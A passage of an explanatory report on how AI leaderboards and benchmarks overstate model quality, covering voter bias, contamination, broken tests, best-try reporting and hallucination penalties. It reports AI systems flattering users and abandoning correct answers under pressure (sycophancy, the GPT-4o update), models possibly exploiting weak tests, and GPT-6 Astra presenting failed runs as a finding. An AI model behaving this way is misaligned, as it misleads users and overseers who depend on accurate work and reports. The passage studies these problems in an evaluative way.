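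No audit in 2026 appears to have repeated the search for hidden variants. Yang and Chen took the figure of 27 from Singh and colleagues and asked how much hidden testing a published lead could withstand. They applied this mainly to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed benchmarks, and found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically meaningful even if nobody had tested variants in private. Messing also treated hidden testing as established and studied how to limit it when AI models do the judging, estimating that a better design, such as averaging over several judges, would reduce the opportunity for gaming by about 43%. The only outside count of private variants on Arena therefore still covers three months in early 2025, just before Meta's largest launch of the year. Meta may usually test fewer variants, and other companies may test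 more before their own launches.

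## Experiments on what human voters reward

Honest votes can also distort a ranking if voters prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. Most evidence on voters' preferences comes from statistical analysis of past votes. Researchers have rarely run the cleaner test of showing people the same content in two different styles.

### Accuracy, length and formatting

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. A language model scored the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. Fradkin and colleagues then estimated how much accuracy, length, formatting and wording each affected the vote. The table shows how often an answer with one advantage would beat an otherwise identical answer, for a voter with average tastes. (The first row and the last follow from their published coefficients.)

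| Advantage | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 9 | 53% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Includes a table | 54% |
| Has no tentative wording | 52% |

Accuracy mattered more than anything else in the study, but mainly because voters rejected bad answers. Small errors had little effect, because voters either forgave or missed them. By the same coefficients, an answer one standard deviation longer than a perfectly accurate one would beat it 52% of the time with an accuracy of 7, but only 29% of the time with an accuracy of 3. An estimated 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, though mistakes by the AI judge may explain some of that.

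Length had a smaller effect on Compar:IA, a similar arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compared 127,092 pairs of answers and accounted for many features of style at once. An advantage of one standard deviation in length raised the odds of winning by 8%, in bold text by 11% and in variety of vocabulary by 17%. Between two otherwise equally good models, the one with the advantage would win 52%, 53% and 54% of votes respectively. Bold text helped much less when the user had sent several messages before voting.

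Length looks far more influential in raw vote counts. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, but that figure doesn't account for better models writing longer answers. Some people also want the detail. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that 32% of participants praised detail in their feedback and 12% praised brevity. So people prefer long answers partly because they are more complete, but nobody has established how much of the preference this explains.

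### Confidence and warmth

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly Arena votes favoured various traits, with positive scores for traits that voters rewarded. Confident statements scored 0.10, almost the same as factual correctness at 0.11. Admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. Fradkin and colleagues also found a small penalty for tentative wording, and a smaller one for assertive wording. The evidence that voters penalise uncertainty is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reward confidence.

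Both effects are small, but a developer might still act on them. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that removing tentative wording helps an answer nearly as much as raising its accuracy from 9 to 10, and it is much easier to do.

Tone had a larger effect. In April 2025 Arena used a language model to classify the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They lost narrowly even to very negative answers, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

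### How Arena adjusts for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a way to remove some of these effects from the ratings. It starts by counting each answer's headers, lists and bold phrases, and its length in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total. For length, this gives

$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

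An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 scores 0.33, while 520 against 500 scores only 0.02, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS puts the four features on a common scale and adds them to the formula that turns votes into ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, each $\gamma$ is the advantage that one feature of style gives, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. LMSYS fits the strengths and style effects to the votes together. If a model tends to win only when its answers are longer, the calculation attributes those wins mostly to length and lowers the model's strength. Arena then ranks the models by strength alone.

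In the 2024 data, length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the other three features exceeded 0.031. Between equally strong models, one unit of extra length on the common scale therefore meant winning 56% of votes, equivalent to about 43 points of Arena rating. One unit of extra lists was worth about 5 points. The adjustment moved some well-known models a long way:

| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
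|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

In April 2025 Arena extended the method to tone and emoji. Grok-3 and the version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for voters fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that makes a similar adjustment for style and also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. In August 2025 Arena found that style had different effects for answers based on web searches, so it left its search leaderboard unadjusted while it investigated.

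Adjusting a ranking for style does not necessarily make it a better guide to ability. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, the adjustment lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and dropped Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of benchmark performance. The correlation was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for length and language as well. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 is well within the margin of error, but neither adjustment showed any sign of improving the correlation. Good models may organise their answers better, in which case adjusting for style removes some real differences in quality along with the effects of presentation.

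Adjusting for style reduces the reward for padding but not for flattery or plausible errors, because it can only correct for what it measures. If an answer wins because it flatters the user, or because it gives a false date that the user has no reason to doubt, length and bold text don't explain the win, so the win is attributed to the model's strength.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers, using three sets of human judgments: 12,759 Arena votes, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In Arena, the more agreeable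 answer won in 28.4% of votes and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In the remaining votes, the two answers were equally agreeable. The table gives this gap for different kinds of claim.

| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
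| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since agreeing with a user who is right is correct. But in Arena the gap was widest in the last row, which would include someone who wrongly blames a friend for a quarrel. The gap was also larger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8 points). The two answers usually came from different models and so differed in other ways, so agreement may not have decided all of these votes.

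Arena may be especially prone to this bias because the person who judges the answers also wrote the question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that people judging answers to their own questions will favour agreement more than independent judges would, because they often believe the mistake in the question. They did not test this, and the three datasets differ in too many ways to settle it.

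Naveed and Fain (2026) provide some causal evidence in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was told to be mildly agreeable, and one was told to be strongly agreeable. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The version told to prioritise accuracy ended up right 82% of the time, the one with no special instructions 60%, and the strongly agreeable one 9%.

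On five-point scales, people rated the accurate version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary one. The instructions changed the model's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have objected to bluntness. They also weren't choosing between a true answer and a false one. The experiment shows that a more reliable assistant can be less popular, but a politer version of the accurate assistant might have been rated as highly as the ordinary one.

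### Does training on preferences make models sycophantic?

Before 2025, the usual view was that people reward sycophancy. The best-known evidence came from Sharma and colleagues, who studied Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. As *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts, they found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

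Shapira and colleagues have since worked out how training could amplify such a preference. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then use its scores to tune the chatbot. In an idealised version of this process, tuning changes the probability of each answer $y$ to

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time, and endorsing it earns one point more than correcting it. With $\beta = 1$, tuning multiplies the odds of an endorsement by $e$, about 2.7, and the model endorses the claim 40% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, it does so 65% of the time. If corrections earn more, the same process makes the model less sycophantic.

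To see how often reward models favour agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues took questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then generated several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

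Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that preference training had little overall effect on sycophancy. They tested three small open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, but before preference training, the models were already about as sycophantic as they were at the end. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. On the benchmark that tests whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, preference training improved two of the three models.

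These findings are compatible. If corrections earn more reward on most questions, preference training can leave average sycophancy unchanged while making it worse on a minority of questions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* adds that common tests do not separate how far a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Post-training as a whole, which includes learning from example answers, changes that initial firmness far more than it changes the effect of the user's claim.

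Voters' tastes could also reach new models indirectly, because developers often train them on answers that older models wrote. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that even neutral preference data can make a model more sycophantic, depending on which model generated the data.

Other kinds of training can have similar effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on grades from an AI judge, which they told either to emphasise or to play down values such as supportiveness. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. They had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. They also cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which training models to be warm made them less accurate.

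### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company over-optimising for approval is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI tunes its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable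 answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

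OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also committed to giving long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to blocking a launch over problems such as hallucination or deception, even when user tests looked good.

All the feedback OpenAI blamed came from inside ChatGPT, and its longer account doesn't mention Arena or any other public leaderboard. The episode therefore shows that optimising for approval can go wrong, but not that a ranking caused the problem. Arena's votes are a similar kind of feedback, though, and voters have usually spent even less time with the model. On Compar:IA, 89% of votes came after a single message from the user, which is too soon to notice that a model agrees with everything.

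### The case for votes

Votes still have advantages over fixed benchmarks. People ask Arena about whatever they are working on, and Singh and colleagues, who criticise Arena, accept that new questions every day let it keep up with what models can do and how people use them. Developers can't memorise answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, although the audit's experiment with Arena data suggested that they can gain by training on similar ones. Since July 2025 Arena has also capped the number of votes it counts from the most frequently repeated prompts.

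Votes also track ability reasonably well, as the correlation of 0.72 on Compar:IA indicates. Among ten models in *RSI Arena*, human ratings correlated with benchmark progress at 0.73.

Votes can also reveal differences that benchmarks miss. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that picks whichever of ten models' answers best suits each user's tastes. They predict that users would prefer its choice to the best single model's answer 65% of the time, even though the models it chose had an average benchmark score of 63, against 70 for the single model.

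Arena has started to collect other evidence to detect errors that users can't see. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents that also counts behaviour such as retries and downloads. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and "deceptive completion" in real sessions.

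## Whether high scores hold on new questions and repeated tries

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability for at least four reasons. The model may have learned the test's questions and answers during training. Its developer may have trained it on so many similar tasks that the score is a poor guide to its performance on other tasks. Flaws in the scoring may let wrong or incomplete answers pass. Or the developer may have tried several times and published only the best result.

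No single check catches all of these. Testing a model on new questions of the same type will show whether it memorised the old ones, but not whether it practised that type of question, because the practice helps with the new questions too.

### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model sees a description of each problem but not the tests that its changes must pass. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty problems from the original SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that every leading model the company tested could recall parts of the benchmark.

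OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solution and tried different ways to get each model to recall the details. A version of GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem after seeing a few words of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from another fix. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the task and the line numbers of the change. For the worst cases, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

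Recall of this kind doesn't show how much memory raised the scores, but OpenAI found a clue in 31 problems that GPT-5.2 had solved even though the company considered them almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description did not. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, and the best score on the benchmark had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. Memory could therefore have mattered about as much as half a year of progress, although some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses.

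This is strong evidence of contamination but not of cheating. The problems and their solutions come from public code that many developers use for training, so a model can absorb them even if no developer was targeting the benchmark. Similarly, retests on new questions can reveal a gap between score and ability, but they can't show whether a developer trained on the test deliberately or filtered its data badly.

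Test material is also hard to filter out of training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that a paraphrased test question can get past a filter that looks for matching text, and that a model can pick up test material from datasets that others derived from the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more careful check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that meant the same thing in different words. A developer that looked only for identical passages could wrongly report, in good faith, that its data were clean.

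### How scores change on new material

The most direct test for memorised answers is to write new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for a popular set of school mathematics problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems than on the old ones at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. All of these models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that every high score is inflated.

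A more recent retest also came out well for the models. The research group Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly ten years old, so the models had probably read a lot about it. Epoch's researchers therefore also tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the results at each game's hardest setting:

| Player | Original game | Sequel |
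|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% of runs won | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | 85% | About 95% |

The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the doubling isn't a sign that GPT-6 Astra plays the sequel better. But it did gain on the top players, winning a fifth as often as they did in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel. If its results had depended mainly on what people had written about the original, it should have fallen further behind them.

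Models can also fail new tests for reasons that have little to do with contamination. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduced 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting shapes and tangled loops, with five questions of each kind. GPT-5.5 got 9 of the 85 questions right and Claude Fable 5 got 3, while three people averaged 96%. A buyer could not have predicted Fable 5's result from its very high scores on reasoning and coding leaderboards. Those scores could still be accurate, because counting loops is a different skill from writing code.

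### Practising the type of task

The 1,535 training tasks in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* are also a good example of training for a type of task. They were meant to improve models at long jobs on a computer's command line. The overlap check included three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests this skill and makes up a tenth of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Such training breaks no rule and may well benefit people who use the command line. But if one developer has done a lot of it and another has done none, their leaderboard scores partly reflect that difference in training.

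Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tried to remove this advantage in *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (2024) by giving every model the same additional training on material relevant to the task before comparing scores. Newer models had beaten older ones pretrained with the same amount of computing power, but most of that lead disappeared after the additional training. Much of the apparent progress in building models had come from preparing them better for the kind of question in the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt later studied a method based on the same idea, tune-before-test, as a remedy for overtaking on leaderboards.

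This correction may not always be needed. A company that wants an AI model to run its servers has no reason to care whether the model's skill came from pretraining or from practice. The correction matters to someone who uses the score to judge general ability or to find out which developer has the better method of building models. It can't show whether a developer trained for the task to gain rank or to please customers.

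### Tests that pass or fail the wrong answers

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was that many of its problems were unfair. The company took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests required details that were missing from the problem description, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

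That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score in February was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. Beyond 84%, a developer could raise the score mainly through a model that guessed or remembered what the tests required.

OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The same questioning by GPT-5 had found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Within eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Later in 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark as well, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation. AI agents working with a human reviewer judged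 200 of the tasks (27.4%) broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

Some of the broken tasks make a model look better than it is because their tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4%.

These figures imply that models were getting credit on broken tasks. If the engineers were right that only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little can explain at most 9.4 points of this. On the remaining 5% or more of the benchmark, the model passed despite overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions. It may have inferred what the tests required from the surrounding code or remembered the original solution. The agents counted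 fewer broken tasks, which lowers the 14.4% minimum to 7.7%.

A model can benefit from a weak test without trying to exploit it, since it may have stopped too early by mistake. OpenAI's audit does not separate such mistakes from deliberate exploitation. *BAITBENCH* tries to measure deliberate exploitation more directly by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and recording whether AI agents take them.

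Benchmarks outside programming also have faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that the official answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of them. A perfect physicist would score about 84% on that set, and a model could score higher only by matching some of the faulty official answers. In October 2026 Epoch announced reviews of eight benchmarks. According to Mantell and Stewart, it had verified one, found three flawed, and could not judge the other four because too little information about them had been published.

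Operators can correct an answer key, but developers may already have made decisions based on scores from the old one. OpenAI uses results like these when deciding whether a model is safe to release, so a faulty benchmark can mislead the company that runs it as well as its customers.

### The best try and every try

Language models' outputs usually involve some randomness, so two runs of the same test rarely give the same score. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of one percentage point across runs. The best of five runs will on average be 1.2 points above the model's average score, and the best of ten will be 1.5 points above. The scores of leading models often differ by less than that.

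Meta's launch of Llama 4 on Arena, the best-known case of choosing which result to report, involved different versions of a model rather than repeated runs of one version.

Counting a question as solved when any one of several tries succeeds can produce a much larger gain. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, shows how much this can hide. Its benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, a model passes a family on the strictest measure only if it answers all four questions correctly on repeated attempts.

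Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The table gives the results for the best five.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Families passed, if one success in four tries is enough | 100% |
| Families passed, if every answer must be right | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The difference was far greater for weaker models. All 12 models that the paper presents as representative scored at least 98.5% on the lenient measure, but the lowest score on the strict measure was 18.6%.

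A high single-try score can go with a much lower score for getting everything right, because small chances of error add up. If a model has probability $p$ of answering correctly each time, and its errors are independent, it will get $k$ answers in a row right with probability $p^k$. For $p = 0.97$ and $k = 4$, this is 89%. The result also depends on whether the errors are spread evenly or confined to a few questions, as these three imaginary models show:

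| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 4 tries | Right on all 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on 3% of questions, always right on the rest | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Right 70% of the time on a tenth of questions, always right on the rest | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| Right 97% of the time on every question | 97% | 89% | 74% |

A user could learn which questions to avoid giving the first model, since it fails the same ones every time. The third model is much harder to work with, because any answer might be wrong and a successful trial run is little evidence that it will succeed again.

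The real models seem closest to the one in the middle. To pass a family, a model needs at least eight correct answers, from four questions with two or more tries each. If its errors were independent, even a model that was right 98% of the time would pass only 85% of families, and one that was right 97% of the time would pass 78%. The top five averaged 85.8%, so their errors must cluster in certain questions or families. They also passed every family when one success was enough, so they were mostly failing at things they could sometimes do.

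GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Google's AI reliability test with 92.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Google did not design a test that its own models would win. It has also kept 432 of the questions private, which should make memorised answers less of a problem than they were on SWE-bench Verified.

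These failure rates are higher than users would see on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. But this selection doesn't explain why a model gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next.

Kelly and colleagues blame the problem on standard benchmarks, which reward the hardest thing a model can do and hide its lapses on simple tasks. This explanation has some merit, because raising a model from 97% to 99% adds only two points on a single-try leaderboard but would add 14 on one that required eight independent answers to be right. However, the study does not test whether a different leaderboard would have produced more reliable models. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and more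 time to reason helped much less with these than with text. Models may misread pictures because vision is hard to get right, whatever developers have an incentive to work on.

Lapses of this size matter most when an AI agent has to complete many steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and can't notice and repair its mistakes, will fail more than half of all jobs with 23 or more steps. This calculation is pessimistic because many real agents can repair some of their mistakes, but a single-try score on separate questions doesn't measure how well they do it.

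### From benchmarks to real work

Epoch has compared benchmark results with models' performance on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks ranging from designing graphics to planning research projects. Graders used Epoch's standards for its employees, and a model had to meet all of them before Epoch would consider handing over the task. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks once, with about as much background as a new employee. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the standards on average.

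Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% did not mean the models had done 65% of the job. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgment. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the test runs could not return any answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A busy reader could easily have believed the finding, and an ordinary benchmark with a fixed answer key would probably not have included a mistake like that.

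Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that again none of them met the employee standard. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Even the highest benchmark scores therefore don't guarantee that a model can do this kind of work without someone checking it.

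Hong and colleagues think that training to the benchmark is one reason scores exceed performance on real work. They also point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, which would produce a gap even if nobody trained for them. A single index also hides large differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a small lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering, 167 to 164.

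*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences in another test of professional work, with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although Kan and colleagues thought it was bad at software engineering. Epoch's tasks all come from one small research organisation, so the results on them may partly reflect the kind of work that organisation does.

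Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping such tasks keeps the test difficult, but it makes the average score understate how much of the work the models can already do.

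## Before and after: hallucination rates once a ranking penalised wrong answers

Accuracy scoring is so old and common that nobody can compare models built before it with models built after it. The effect of an error penalty is easier to study because we know when a prominent one began. On 16 November 2025 Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention. In January 2026 the company added it to its Intelligence Index. If developers respond to rankings, the models they released over the following months should have guessed less.

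Artificial Analysis hoped labs would respond to its ranking by making their models more reliable. In the launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the company complained that ordinary scoring gives "models (and the labs training them)" a reason to attempt every question. It also published 600 of its own questions to help labs improve reliability.

### What the benchmark measures

The original version of the benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short, exact answer. For example, the answer to a question about the heat content of a type of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The model being tested can't look anything up and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model marks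 each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For the coke question, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

The main result is the net score, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (which led with 4.8), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.

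Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which covers only the questions that the model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{abstained}}$$

In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Of the 43% of questions it failed to answer correctly, it answered 86% wrongly, which is about 37% of all the questions. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 6%.

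Journalists often misread this rate as a share of all answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". But the article also reports that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on at most 2.3% of the questions.

### Which models guessed less

The table tracks the main models of eight developers on the original questions, mostly at their highest reasoning settings. Most of the figures come from the March 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. Figures for newer models come from the April and September versions, and figures for Claude Opus 4.1 come from the benchmark's launch. The last column, the rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 are calculated from the published scores.

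| Developer | Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 87% | 53% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 91% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 41% | 82% | 49% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 38% | 51% | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 44% | 80% | 45% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
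| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 60% | 32% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 61% | 33% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 36% | 20% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 41% | 64% | 38% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 32% at most | 17% | 17% at most |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 | 29% | 90% | 64% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 27% | 34% | 25% |
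| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash | 25% | 91% | 68% |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash (February 2026) | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | 22% | 88% | 69% |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.1 | 20% | 67% | 53% |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5 | 26% | 89% | 66% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | 29% | 80% | 57% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 33% | 82% | 54% |

By April 2026, four of the eight developers had cut their hallucination rates by more than a third. Anthropic's rate rose to 61% with Claude Opus 4.6, then fell to 36% with Claude Opus 4.7, a quarter below its level when the benchmark launched. OpenAI's rate was higher than at launch, and MiniMax's and DeepSeek's were about the same.

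Google's record is the best evidence that the penalty had an effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost exactly as many correct answers as Gemini 3 Pro, but little more than half as many wrong ones. Z.ai made an even larger reduction with GLM-5, though accuracy fell by about two points. A developer that trained its models for an error penalty would expect results like these. The change didn't extend to all of Google's models, as the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still had a hallucination rate of 82%.

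xAI's fall probably came at a higher price. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model in April, but it was not among the three highest net scores, the third of which was 20. A model with a rate of 17% can score no more than 20 only if its accuracy is below about 32%. Grok 4 had managed 41%, so the newer model gave far fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

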